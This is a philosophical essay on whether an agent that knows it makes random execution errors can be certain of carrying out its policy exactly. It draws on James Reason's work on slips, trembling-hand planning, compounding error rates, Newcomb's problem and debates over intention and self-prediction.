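# Can an agent be certain that it will carry out its policy exactly, given random execution errors?

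## What does it mean to carry out a policy exactly, and what counts as an execution error?

An agent that has decided to follow a plan can still sometimes do something else by accident. Several fields have separately asked what an agent that knows this about itself should believe about its own future acts. Philosophers of action ask whether an intention entitles a person to be sure of acting on it. Decision theorists argue over whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts. Game theorists give their players a small chance of making the wrong move, and some computer scientists write planning algorithms for robots that occasionally issue the wrong command. These fields use different words for nearly the same things, so this section starts by defining the terms.

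In the early 1970s James Reason, then a psychology lecturer at the University of Leicester, was about to put tea leaves in a teapot when his cat howled for food. He opened a tin and spooned cat food into the teapot. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) retells the story in reviewing one of the books by Reason, who went on to spend his career studying errors of this kind. There was nothing wrong with his plan, since he still wanted tea and knew how to make it. A minute earlier he would have said that he was about to put tea leaves in the pot, which raises the question of whether he was entitled to be certain of it.

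A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on planning for robots, defines a strategy, its word for a policy, as a function from the whole history of states and acts so far to the next act. Unlike a list of things to do, a policy also covers unexpected events, so a full policy for making tea includes what to do if there is already something else in the pot. A *commitment* is a policy the agent has settled on and does not reconsider when the time comes to act. The agent's *credence* in a proposition is the probability it gives to that proposition, and the propositions that matter here are mostly about its own acts.

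An *execution error* (also called a slip or a tremble) is a random event that makes the agent perform an act other than the one its policy prescribes. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent in some state intends to issue one of three commands. It issues that command with probability 0.9 and the other two with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. Yu and colleagues record each step of a run as a triple: the state, the act the agent intended, and the act it actually instructed. *Exact execution* means that the intended and actual acts match in every triple of the run.

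A single error, however harmless, means that the agent has not executed its policy exactly. Reason notes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that most errors have no consequences and that many go unnoticed by the person who makes them, so an agent can fail to execute its policy exactly and never find out. Omissions also count as errors, because doing nothing when the policy prescribes an act departs from the policy. Reason thinks they are probably the most common type of error. But exact execution depends only on what the agent does in situations that actually arise. Someone who would certainly have fumbled the fire procedure can still have executed the day's policy exactly if there was no fire.

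An agent also can't guarantee exact execution simply by deciding on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out a common view in decision theory that an agent directly controls only the options it can adopt at will now. It carries out a sequence of choices by making each one when its time comes. So when an agent commits on Monday to a course of acts, most of those acts are not yet under its direct control.

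### What an execution error is not

Reason defines error more broadly than the definition above, including every case where a planned sequence of activities misses its goal, unless outside chance caused the failure. He uses "slips and lapses" for acts that depart from the plan, which may itself be fine, as when a physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A physician who carefully applies the wrong formula has executed a poor policy exactly, which Reason calls a mistake. The 1990 definition quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course describes slips and lapses as failures in carrying out or remembering an action sequence, whether or not the plan behind it was adequate. Only slips and lapses are execution errors, so an agent could be certain of executing its policy exactly and still be uncertain of success.

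Changing one's mind is also different from making an execution error. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 involved both, according to Darby's summary of Reason's account. An unintended slip at the start of the experiment left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators could not bring the power back up to the intended level, and they deliberately continued the test. The low setting was an execution error. Continuing violated the safety procedures, but it was a decision, and the operators' acts matched what they meant to do. An agent worried that it will *reconsider* has a problem with the firmness of its commitment, and that problem would remain even if it never made an execution error.

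Deliberate randomness can look like an execution error. Suppose a goalkeeper's policy is to dive left or right depending on a mental coin toss. Neither dive is an error in itself, but ignoring the coin would be. Similarly, the random acts that designers build into learning systems for exploration are part of the policy, though an observer who sees only a single odd act may be unable to tell whether it was exploration or an error.

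An agent can also fail through bad luck without making an error. In Reason's example, falling space debris strikes down a pedestrian in the middle of the road. The pedestrian does not reach the other side, but has made no error. Yu and colleagues draw the corresponding line for robots. They point out that earlier work on noisy effectors treats the command as perfect and puts the uncertainty in how the environment carries it out, while a trembling hand puts the uncertainty in which command the agent gives. I think any such line is less firm than it looks, because it depends on how the act is described. If a motor drifts after receiving a command, the drift is an execution error if the act is "move block 3", but part of the environment if the act is "send the command to move block 3". It is important to keep to one description, because otherwise an agent could become certain about its acts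 just by narrowing what counts as an act until nothing can go wrong with it.

### How small errors add up

Let the probability of an error at each step be e, and let the errors be independent, so that a slip at one step makes a slip at any other neither likelier nor less likely. The agent gets one step right with probability 1 − e, two steps with probability (1 − e)², and n steps with probability

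(1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the probability of exact execution is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. On these assumptions, an agent that is 99.9 per cent reliable at every step should think it more likely than not that it will depart from its policy within a thousand steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the length of task that a system completes without error with probability s, which in the present notation is roughly ln(s) / ln(1 − e). At an error rate of one in a thousand, the agent has an even chance of exact execution over about 693 steps and a 99 per cent chance over about 10. To be 99 per cent sure of executing a thousand steps exactly, it would need an error rate near one in a hundred thousand.

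The independence assumption doesn't fit people very well. Reason lists the belief that errors are random among the myths of his subject. He says that errors take recurrent and predictable forms, and that different people make them in the same situations. British studies of trains passing signals at danger traced a very large share of the cases to a relatively small number of signals. An event can have causes and patterns and still be random from the agent's side, in the sense that the agent cannot tell beforehand which step will go wrong and can only put a probability on it. But these patterns mean that errors cluster, which changes the answer a good deal.

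The average error rate could stay at one in a thousand, for instance, while all the errors fall on bad days. On one day in ten the agent is tired and errs at one step in a hundred, and on the other nine it never errs. A thousand steps within one day then all go right with probability of about 0.90. In the extreme case, where a single bad event spoils every step at once, the probability is 0.999. Correlation can also lower the probability. If exactly one of the thousand steps must go wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step still has a 0.001 risk of error, but exact execution has probability zero. So the per-step error rate hardly constrains the probability of exact execution unless we also know how the errors are correlated.

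Sinha and colleagues measured a case where the error rate is not constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then fed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models had the plan and all the knowledge they needed, and only had to carry it out. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but the best model in this experiment, answering without written-out reasoning, had less than an even chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. A constant error rate of about one step in 22 would give the same odds. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier turns, its accuracy at turn 100 fell further the more errors they planted, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

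Self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, does not reduce the probability of exact execution. The probability of a flawless run is the probability of getting step one right, times the probability of getting step two right after a flawless step one, and so on, and none of these factors depends on what happens after an error. The other effect in the experiment does matter for exact execution, because accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the record contained no errors.

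### Conditional probability, and two standard problems

The conditional probability of X given A, written P(X | A), is the probability of X on the supposition that A holds. The usual formula is

P(X | A) = P(X and A) / P(A).

If Reason gives probability 0.001 to spooning cat food into the pot, and 0.0008 to doing so *and* noticing immediately, then his probability of noticing, given the slip, is 0.0008/0.001, or 0.8. If he is instead certain that he won't slip, both probabilities are zero, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. So under this formula, an agent that gives zero probability to departing from its policy has no conditional credences about what would happen if it did.

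Philosophers disagree about whether that is a fact about rational belief or only about the formula. Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* that conditional probability has typically been defined as the ratio, while others treat it as basic and hold that the ratio at best agrees with it. The best-known advocate of the second view is Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. He observes that someone who has learned that a die landed odd gives probability zero to its having landed even, yet the probability that it landed even, *given* that it landed even, is surely 1. I find that hard to deny. But treating conditional probability as basic only allows such credences. In less trivial cases, such as what would happen if a committed agent broke its commitment, something else still has to determine the value.

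This question becomes pressing when an agent's act is evidence about something the act does not cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

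| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential expected value* weighs each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. V(A) is the sum, over the possible states S, of P(S | A) times the value of doing A in S. If the forecast is right 99 per cent of the time whichever way the agent chooses, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. *Causal expected value* instead uses the probabilities of states that the act cannot influence. The choice cannot change whether the money is in the box, so if p is the agent's credence that it is, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

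The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure if the players are similar enough. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In this example, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting pays 1 more whatever the other player does, so it has the higher causal expected value. But if the players are psychological twins whose choices match 99 times in 100, cooperating has an evidential value of 1.98, compared with 1.02 for defecting.

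A predictor's misreading of the agent's policy is also easily confused with an execution error. If the predictor reads the policy correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the agent independently slips 1 per cent of the time, the prediction and the act agree in about 98 per cent of cases. When they disagree, it is usually because either the predictor misread a policy that the agent followed, or the agent failed to follow a policy that the predictor read correctly. In the second case, an agent whose policy is to take one box takes both and gets $1,001,000, so an execution error can benefit the agent.

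If the agent is certain that it will take one box, P(takes both) is zero. The evidential value of taking both is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by that probability, and the agent has nothing to compare its choice with. The causal formula doesn't involve this division. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the same 0/0 for an agent that knows its own behaviour in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Pruss (2026) finds the problem behind Good's theorem, which is usually taken to mean that, under certain conditions, more information never lowers the expected value of a perfectly rational choice. That reading requires an agent who is certain to maximise expected utility.

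### Four candidate answers

So what may an agent believe about its own exact execution, given that it sometimes slips? There are four answers to consider.

1. It may be fully certain, with credence 1 that every act will match the policy and error ruled out. Whoever holds this owes an explanation of what in the commitment outweighs a known error rate. A widely held principle of David Lewis's, which Hájek discusses, has credence follow known chance, and an agent that knows its chance of slipping is 0.001 would then be wrong to give it zero.

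2. It may be certain of its choice but not of the performance. Reason could be sure that he had decided on tea while leaving it open what his hand would do with the spoon. This depends on there being a clear point at which choosing stops and doing begins.

3. It should have a credence just below 1. For a single act this is the natural reading of the arithmetic. Over a long course "just below" may be badly wrong, since 0.999 per step came to 0.37 over a thousand independent steps.

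4. It may give exact execution probability 1 and still not rule out error. Probability textbooks warn that probability 0 does not imply impossible: a fair coin could land heads on every toss forever, though the probability of that is zero. An agent could regard a slip in the same way. But the chance of a slip would then have to be actually zero, and a small positive one won't do. With independent errors at any fixed positive rate and no last step, the textbook warning applies to the opposite event, and it is exact execution that has probability zero while remaining possible.

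## Does intending to do something entitle you to be certain that you will do it?

An agent that knows its error rate but is still certain it will carry out its policy needs a reason for that certainty, and the obvious candidate is its intention. When a friend asks whether you are coming to a wedding, you normally think about whether you would enjoy it and what the journey costs, and once you have decided, you say "I'll be there." You have made a statement about the future without using any evidence of how reliably you turn up to things.

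Cognitivists about intention hold that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism* (Alonso 2020) calls this view doxasticism. Its supporters think that only a belief could explain the special knowledge people have of their own intentional acts, or the way intentions help people coordinate.

Defenders of this view disagree about how strong the belief has to be. Paul Grice set the strongest requirement, arguing in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971) that someone who intends to do something is sure that he will do it. He imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. His puzzled listener complains that he should have said he intended to go *if* he wasn't in prison. Gilbert Harman (1976) and David Velleman require outright belief, which means treating the question of what you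 will do as closed. Kieran Setiya requires only that, in doubtful cases, the agent be more confident of doing the act than they would otherwise be.

Marušić and Schwenkler (2018), in *Intending is Believing*, also have outright belief in mind and say that credences are not their topic. They go further than Harman in holding that an intention is itself a belief, rather than something that merely comes with one. The agent reaches this belief by thinking about what is worth doing rather than about what is likely. A student who hasn't studied may believe for that reason that she will fail an exam. She may instead believe it because she has decided to fail, perhaps to impress someone. Only the belief that rests on her decision is an intention.

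Outright belief falls short of certainty. Most people believe outright that they locked the front door this morning, but few are certain of it. So only Grice's of these versions connects intention with full certainty, and it doesn't show that the certainty is justified. If intending an act requires being sure of doing it, an agent with good reason to doubt itself may have to conclude that it should intend only something weaker, such as trying.

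### Why think that an intention is a belief?

"I will be at the party, but I may not be" sounds close to a contradiction, while "I intend to be at the party, but I may not make it" sounds fine. If intending is believing, the second sentence ought to sound odd too. Marušić and Schwenkler explain the difference by comparing "I intend" with "I believe". Someone who says "I believe it's raining" suggests that he isn't quite sure, or he would have said "It's raining". They argue that "I will" is likewise the plain way to express an intention, and that people say "I intend" when they are less than fully committed or see something that might stop them. Since "I will" also expresses a belief, they take the intention and the belief to be the same state.

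Donald Davidson had already suggested that perhaps saying you will do something requires you to believe it, but intending to do it does not. A man who tells you he will be at the party gives you something to rely on, which he shouldn't do if he doubts he will be there. But he might have that doubt, still intend to go, and not tell anyone. Marušić and Schwenkler object that this leaves people with no way to express an intention as opposed to a belief. The objection seems weak, because "I intend to" looks like a good way to do that.

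Marušić and Schwenkler also argue from their example of a wedding, in which Daniel settles whether he *will* go by settling whether *to* go. This is easy to understand if his decision and his belief about the future are the same thing. Sarah Paul (2009) instead says that Daniel decides and then infers from his decision that he will go. That inference is only as good as his evidence that his decisions usually take effect. Marušić and Schwenkler's account is simpler, as they say, but the extra step is useful to an agent that sometimes slips, because it lets the agent account for its error rate.

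Intending to do something also means planning around it. If Petra intends to be in Paris in February, she arranges to meet friends there rather than in New York, and she books a bike tour to Versailles rather than to Long Island. Even wanting badly to go to Paris wouldn't require any of this. Schwenkler repeats the point in later work with a conference trip, arguing that booking a hotel room makes sense only if you believe you will be there. That seems too strong. Someone who sees a 2 per cent chance of missing the trip loses $4 on average by paying $200 for a room in advance, a small price for having somewhere to sleep. High credence explains the booking just as well as outright belief does, and neither explanation requires certainty.

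Michael Bratman, whose account of planning Marušić and Schwenkler largely accept, denies that intentions are beliefs but holds that a person's intentions and beliefs should form a consistent picture of her future. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that this commits him to their view. It isn't irrational to imagine rain while believing that it is sunny, because imagining doesn't aim at truth. If intentions have to be consistent with beliefs, they argue, then intentions must aim at truth too. But requiring that an agent's intentions not contradict its beliefs is weaker than requiring the agent to believe that it will do what it intends. An agent that thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of doing what it intends doesn't believe that it will fail, and may well not believe outright that it will succeed.

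### The carbon copier and the cyclist

Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He can't see the lower sheets and has no confidence that the tenth is legible. If it is legible, he still made it intentionally. So he seems to have intended to make ten copies while doubting that he was making them.

Cognitivists have several replies. They can say that the man only intends to *try* to make ten copies, or to press as hard as he can, and that he believes he is doing that. The man also meets Setiya's weaker requirement, since he is more confident of making ten copies than he would be if he weren't aiming to. Marušić and Schwenkler discuss a similar case, Alfred Mele's basketball player, who is good at free throws but sometimes misses. They hold that he intends to hit the basket on the unstated condition that he doesn't accidentally shoot the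 wrong way, and that he believes he will hit it on the same condition. The copier's intention could contain a condition about how well the pressure carries through the paper.

As with the drifting motor, whether the copier knows what he is doing depends largely on how we describe the act. He knows that he is pressing hard and doubts only whether he is making ten copies.

This response works less easily for Bratman's cyclist. He intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bike he tends to go on autopilot and may ride straight past. He hasn't changed his mind, nothing is blocking the road, and he is able to stop. If he fails, he will have omitted an act he still intends to do, which is an execution error. Bratman concludes that a person can intend to do something while doubting that he will do it.

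Marušić and Schwenkler answer by distinguishing two ways in which an intention can be partial. Annie intends to go to a party but admits that she may end up watching Netflix instead. She hasn't fully made up her mind, so both her intention and her belief are weak. Petra, by contrast, is fully set on flying to Paris but knows that the airline workers may strike. Her attitude is firm but its content is partial, since she intends, and believes, that she will fly *if there is no strike*. They think the cyclist is like Petra. A lapse of attention, like a strike, can keep him from doing what he intends without showing that he intends it weakly.

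This preserves the link between intention and belief, but it gives up any claim to certainty about the act. The cyclist believes that he will stop at the bookstore unless he lapses, and he could believe this whether his chance of lapsing were 1 per cent or 60 per cent. For a whole policy, the conditional belief is nearly trivial. An agent that never reconsiders can be sure that it will do what the policy prescribes at every step where it makes no execution error, because that is true by definition, but it can still think exact execution unlikely.

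Marušić and Schwenkler point out that people usually leave such conditions unsaid. Petra says "I'm flying to Paris" even though a volcano in Iceland could ground her flight, because nobody thinks the volcano worth mentioning. On an ordinary day, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip may be just as easy to ignore, but it becomes relevant when someone asks whether the agent will get through a thousand steps without slipping.

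People can fail to act on an intention without a random slip or a change of mind. In *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, Asarnow describes a morning when his alarm went off and he formed the intention to get up at once, but stayed in bed out of laziness. He calls this "execution failure". It seems to be a problem for the view that intentions are beliefs, since a man lying in bed can see that he isn't getting up. An unstated condition about lapses of attention doesn't obviously help, because he is paying attention.

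Richard Holton argues that intentions can be partial, and that partial beliefs go with them. As Archer presents it in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, his argument starts from people who reasonably adopt two competing plans for the same end. For example, someone might plan to drive to an appointment in a car that may not start, and also arrange a lift with a neighbour. All-out intentions to do both would conflict, so Holton says that she partially intends each, and she can partially believe that she will drive and that she will get the lift. Archer objects that Holton hasn't yet explained what partial intentions are, and that all-out intentions are enough to describe such cases. Even if Holton is right about rival plans, his idea doesn't fit the cyclist very well, because the cyclist has only one plan and his doubt is about himself.

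### Intending twenty things at once

Small doubts about single acts also add up when an agent has many intentions at once. Sam Shpall calls the resulting puzzle the calendar paradox. Goldstein (2016) compares it with his own puzzle in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*.

Suppose a woman has twenty appointments this month and intends to keep each one. Her credence that she will keep any given one is 0.98, and the things that could make her miss them are independent. Her credence that she will keep all twenty is then 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. Two rules about intention look reasonable. The first is that you shouldn't intend to do something while believing that you won't do it. The second is that if you may intend each of two things, you may intend to do both. If she applies the second rule repeatedly, she will conclude that she may intend to keep all her appointments. But if she has enough of them,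 she will believe that she won't keep them all, and under the first rule she may not intend to.

With these numbers the two rules don't conflict at twenty appointments, because at 0.67 she still thinks it more likely than not that she will keep them all. Her credence falls below one half at the thirty-fifth appointment, and with a hundred appointments it is about 0.13. Cognitivism causes trouble earlier, since 0.67 already looks too low if intending the whole month requires believing outright that all of it will happen. Grice's requirement that she be sure fails at the first appointment.

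The preface paradox is a similar puzzle about belief. A historian checks every claim in a long book and believes each one, then concedes in the preface that at least one is false. She seems reasonable, although her beliefs can't all be true. Many philosophers conclude that a person can rationally believe each of many claims without believing that they are all true, and they use degrees of belief to explain why.

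In Goldstein's puzzle, Susan plans to visit twenty cathedrals in Europe but can afford only nineteen tickets. She is quite sure that a strike or a special event will close one of them to her, so she plans each visit in detail and also plans to skip at least one. She cannot carry out all of these plans. The conflict is milder for an agent with a shaky hand, which expects to make an error somewhere but doesn't intend to. In that respect it is more like Shpall's agent, who only believes that her plans won't all succeed.

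It seems that an agent may intend to follow a whole policy while doubting that it will follow it exactly. The woman with the diary can say that she intends to keep each appointment and has never formed an intention about the month as a whole. An agent that has settled on a policy can't say this so easily, because it adopted the whole policy at once. Under a rule that agents may not intend what they believe they won't do, an agent with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of erring at each step may not intend to follow a policy for a thousand steps, since it should expect to err at least once. That would rule out most long undertakings for anyone who makes mistakes. It seems better to restrict the rule to single acts and let agents intend long courses of action that they expect to get slightly wrong. Intending at every step to do what the policy prescribes may also be a different intention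 from intending to make no errors in the whole run, and most commitments probably involve only the first.

Goldstein proposes that intentions come in degrees, which should obey the laws of probability. An agent then intends a long conjunction of acts less than it intends any one of them, and it fully intends something when the degree is high enough. He suggests measuring the degree by a weighted sum of three dispositions: to do the act, to leave the decision alone rather than reconsider it, and to look for means of carrying it out. This accounts well for the diary. But a random slip affects only the disposition to do the act. On this measure, an agent that never reconsiders and works hard at finding means would intend its policy less than a steadier agent does, only because it is more prone to slips. Marušić and Schwenkler's account has an advantage here because it separates firmness of purpose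 from reliability.

### Relying on yourself without evidence

Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that an agent need not start from its record, contrary to what the argument from error rates assumes. She takes the philosopher Tyler Burge's idea of a default entitlement and applies it to people's reliance on their own agency. A person may go from her reasons for doing something to a decision, and so to a view of the future in which she does it, without first establishing that she is reliable. The entitlement lasts until something shows her to be wrong.

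In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), as White explains in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, Marušić argues that when it is up to you whether you will do something, you should settle the question by weighing the reasons for and against doing it. If you settle it by looking at evidence about yourself, you treat your own choice as if it were out of your control, which he calls epistemic evasion. In White's example, a friend comes into a large sum of money and tells you that he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that he shouldn't, but says he is only predicting. In a case like this, evidence that the right act will be difficult is a reason to try harder or to stay away from the track, not simply a reason to expect failure.

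A random slip is different, because trying harder doesn't prevent it. Holton thinks of resolutions as intentions that defeat contrary inclinations, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. But James Reason had no inclination to put cat food in his teapot, so a resolution would have had nothing to defeat. Nor would he be evading a decision by admitting that such things happen to him, because Marušić's charge applies to matters that are up to the agent, and whether a random error occurs at a given step is not. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that it would not be rational for the basketball player, who lacks total control over how he shoots, to believe outright that he will score.

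Hieronymi gives the example of a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever you do. She says that you should accept that you cannot influence the outcome and plan around the risk. She uses the example for another purpose, but it also fits slips, because any error rate that remains after an agent has taken every precaution is likewise beyond its control. Once the agent knows that rate, it is no longer entitled by default to be certain that it will do what it intends, because the rate is the kind of evidence that overrides that entitlement.

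Hieronymi defends certainty in what she calls the happy cases, where a person predicts that she will do what she also thinks she should do. In one of them, she pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One morning, on the sofa, she loses her resolve but remains confident that they will restore it, and at 7:30 she decides to go. Her certainty doesn't stop the decision from being hers. But she is certain about what she will *decide*, and she could be just as certain of that while leaving open a small chance that she will put on her slippers by mistake and walk out in them.

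People's confidence that they will do something can also be compared with whether they do it, at least for forgetting. In *Forgetting We Forget*, Ericson (2011) offered subjects a delayed payment that they would get only if they remembered to claim it, and used choices with real money at stake to infer how likely they thought they were to claim it. For instance, someone who turns down a certain $15 for $20 that she has to claim later is acting as if her chance of claiming it is at least 75 per cent, leaving aside her attitude to risk. The subjects' choices implied a chance of at least 75 per cent, but only about half of them claimed the money.

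Some of those who didn't claim may have changed their minds and decided it wasn't worth the bother, so the result doesn't measure forgetting alone. And since 75 per cent is a lower bound, we can't tell from it whether any of the subjects felt certain. But a subject who knew how often people in her position claimed the money, and had no special evidence about her own memory, would have had no good grounds for certainty, however sincerely she intended to claim it.

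### Planning around your own failures

White accepts that something is wrong with the gambler's attitude, but he thinks that imperfect agents also have a responsibility to manage themselves, which requires predicting where they will go wrong. In his main example, it would be best to phone your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but you know from experience that once you are on the phone you will probably say something cruel. White thinks you should probably send an email instead. You can make this prediction without denying that you would be responsible for the cruel remark. You are only recognising that deciding now to be kind won't settle what you say later.

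White's argument is mostly about free and intentional conduct, where Marušić's objection is strongest. He notes that the conflict wouldn't arise if self-management were only about unintentional or compulsive behaviour. Planning around random slips, which are unintentional, is therefore easier to defend than the kind of self-management White argues for.

White does limit the use of self-prediction. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he decides he may as well tell it now, when it will make him popular. White thinks this is the wrong way to deal with a weakness. He holds that a reason for settling for second best counts only if it wouldn't conflict with doing the best thing. Sparing your mother's feelings therefore counts, since a kind phone call would also have spared them, but Pierre's popularity doesn't,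 since he can gain it only by betraying his friend.

An agent with a long policy can easily reason like Pierre. If it expects to make an error somewhere, it may think that it probably won't follow the policy perfectly anyway, so a deliberate departure today hardly matters. White wrote his rule for predicted choices, but it seems to apply here too. If convenience wouldn't have justified the departure for an agent that never made errors, the prospect of a later accidental error doesn't make it a good reason.

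White is less sure what to say about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps an almost full pack because it will save her $10 if she relapses. Keeping the pack is compatible with quitting, so White's rule doesn't forbid it, yet throwing it away would make her more likely to succeed. He is inclined to think that improving a plan's chance of success should take priority over limiting the losses if it fails, and not only because of the expected gains. Random lapses call for similar precautions. Bratman's cyclist, for example, could tape a note to his handlebars. Marušić and Schwenkler leave open how we should regard the intention of someone who expects to lapse and takes no such step. If the cyclist does tape up the note, he can reasonably be more confident of stopping at the bookstore, but his extra confidence rests on ordinary evidence that notes work.

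## Can an agent put a probability on its own act, and is choosing the same as doing?

The cyclist who tapes a note to his handlebars before a ride, and then thinks he is more likely to stop at the bookstore, is putting a probability on his own later act. Some decision theorists deny that anyone can put a probability on an act while still deciding whether to do it. If they are right, an agent that is still choosing a policy has no credence about whether it will follow that policy, so we can ask whether that credence may be 1 only after the agent has chosen.

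### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should contain no probabilities for the acts an agent is choosing among. Isaac Levi defended the same thesis, usually summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". One reason for it is that such probabilities seem to have no use. Huttegger (2023) points out in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that they don't enter into causal expected value. To decide between tea and coffee, you need to know how good each would be, but how likely you are to choose tea seems irrelevant.

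Levi's other argument ties credence to betting rates, so that someone with credence 0.9 in rain will pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. Suppose that tea is worth $3 to you this morning and coffee $2.50, and that you can buy tickets that pay out if you choose coffee. One ticket costs $998 and pays $1,000. You should buy it and have coffee, because you gain $2 on the ticket and lose only 50 cents by giving up tea. Another ticket costs $1.80 and pays $2. You should refuse it, because the 20-cent gain is less than the 50 cents you would lose. So you would pay 99.8 cents on the dollar for the first ticket but not 90 cents on the dollar for the second, and no credence in your having coffee is consistent with both choices. Your willingness to bet depends on the net gain and how much you like each drink, not on the odds. Levi concludes that you have no betting rate for your own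 options, and therefore no credence in them.

James Joyce replied in 2002 that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Alan Hájek also rejects the argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). A bet can change what it is supposed to measure. If you offer a friend $1,000 to stay awake until three in the morning, she will probably manage it, but she may still have had a sound opinion before the offer about when she would fall asleep. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments for the thesis in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not crowd out prediction. These replies seem right about the betting argument. The tickets show that betting is a bad way to find out what you think you will drink, but you could still have a view.

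The claim that act probabilities are useless also has exceptions. Joyce's (2009) *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* discusses a case of Andy Egan's in which you have a gun aimed at King Alfred, whose death would bring on a golden age. If you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured. Thirty per cent of people like you have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Killing the king is worth 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0.

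At first your credence that you have the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 21 per cent of people have the lesion and shoot, while only 7 per cent shoot without it, so three-quarters of the people who shoot miss. If you learn that you are going to shoot, the value of shooting falls to −5. Joyce argues that you shouldn't act on the first figure, because it ignores your knowledge that you are inclined to shoot. He thinks you should keep taking your inclinations into account until they give you no new information. With his preferred method of updating, this happens when your credence in the lesion is 0.5 and your probability of shooting is 0.4. He now takes that 0.4 to measure how strongly you are motivated to shoot, rather than simply to predict whether you will, which is a partial concession to Levi.

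Egan's case also matters for an agent that wants to know its own error rate. The figure for people like you is 30 per cent before you choose and 75 per cent after you choose to shoot. An agent can't always look up its error rate and then choose, because the choice may itself be evidence about that rate.

Even if Levi were right about choices, his argument wouldn't apply to slips. Suppose you accidentally spill one cup of tea in a hundred, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $100 if you spill this one by accident. You can't collect by spilling it on purpose. A fair price for the ticket is about $1, just as it would be for a bet on someone else's cup. Buying the ticket might make you careless, but fire insurance can make people careless too, and they still have credences about fires.

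The probability that an agent will do A, when its only other option is B, is

P(does A) = P(does A | chooses A) × P(chooses A) + P(does A | chooses B) × P(chooses B).

If the agent slips 1 per cent of the time, whichever act it chooses, the probability that it does A is 0.99 if it chooses A and 0.01 if it chooses the other act. Someone who accepts Levi's thesis can't assign probabilities to the agent's choices, and so can say only that the overall probability of doing A lies between 0.01 and 0.99. Once the agent has chosen A, the probability is 0.99. So the thesis doesn't prevent an agent that has already committed to a policy from having a credence about exact execution, and it doesn't support setting that credence to 1.

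### Are an agent's options acts or attempts?

If an agent can choose an act and then fail to do it, it matters whether the options it compares are choices or acts. Several philosophers have proposed that an agent's real options are decisions, intentions or attempts, and that whether the act follows depends on the world. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, shows that treating acts as options can lead to absurd advice. He is almost sure that he could raise his arms now, but suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that he is paralysed, and that being paralysed is worth −100,000. A paralysed man doesn't raise his arms, so on the supposition that he raises them, the chance of paralysis is zero and the option is worth 0. Not raising them leaves the chance in place and is worth about −10. On this calculation he should raise his arms in order not to be paralysed, which is absurd. Trying to raise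 them has no such advantage, because a paralysed man can try.

In another of Schwarz's examples, you will be rewarded if you close your eyes unintentionally and punished if you close them intentionally. You sensibly decide to keep them open, so if they close, it will probably be by accident. If "close my eyes" is on your list of options, it has a high expected value, because it is calculated as if your eyes would close in the most likely way, by accident. But you can't choose to do something by accident. Any agent that slips faces a version of this problem, since it can perform each act either by choice or by slipping, and the consequences may differ.

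Treating attempts as the options solves both problems, but Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, objects that an agent may be unable even to try. Bratman's cyclist, for example, rides past the bookstore on autopilot without trying to stop. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if the agent attempts it, but there is an even chance that the agent will fall asleep first and get nothing. Plan B is worth 60, and the agent can start it at once. If we assume that the agent attempts whichever plan it chooses, A is better, by 100 to 60. If we include the chance that it never attempts A, B is better, by 60 to 50. Such lapses probably account for much of what goes wrong with a long policy, if Reason is right that omissions are the most common errors.

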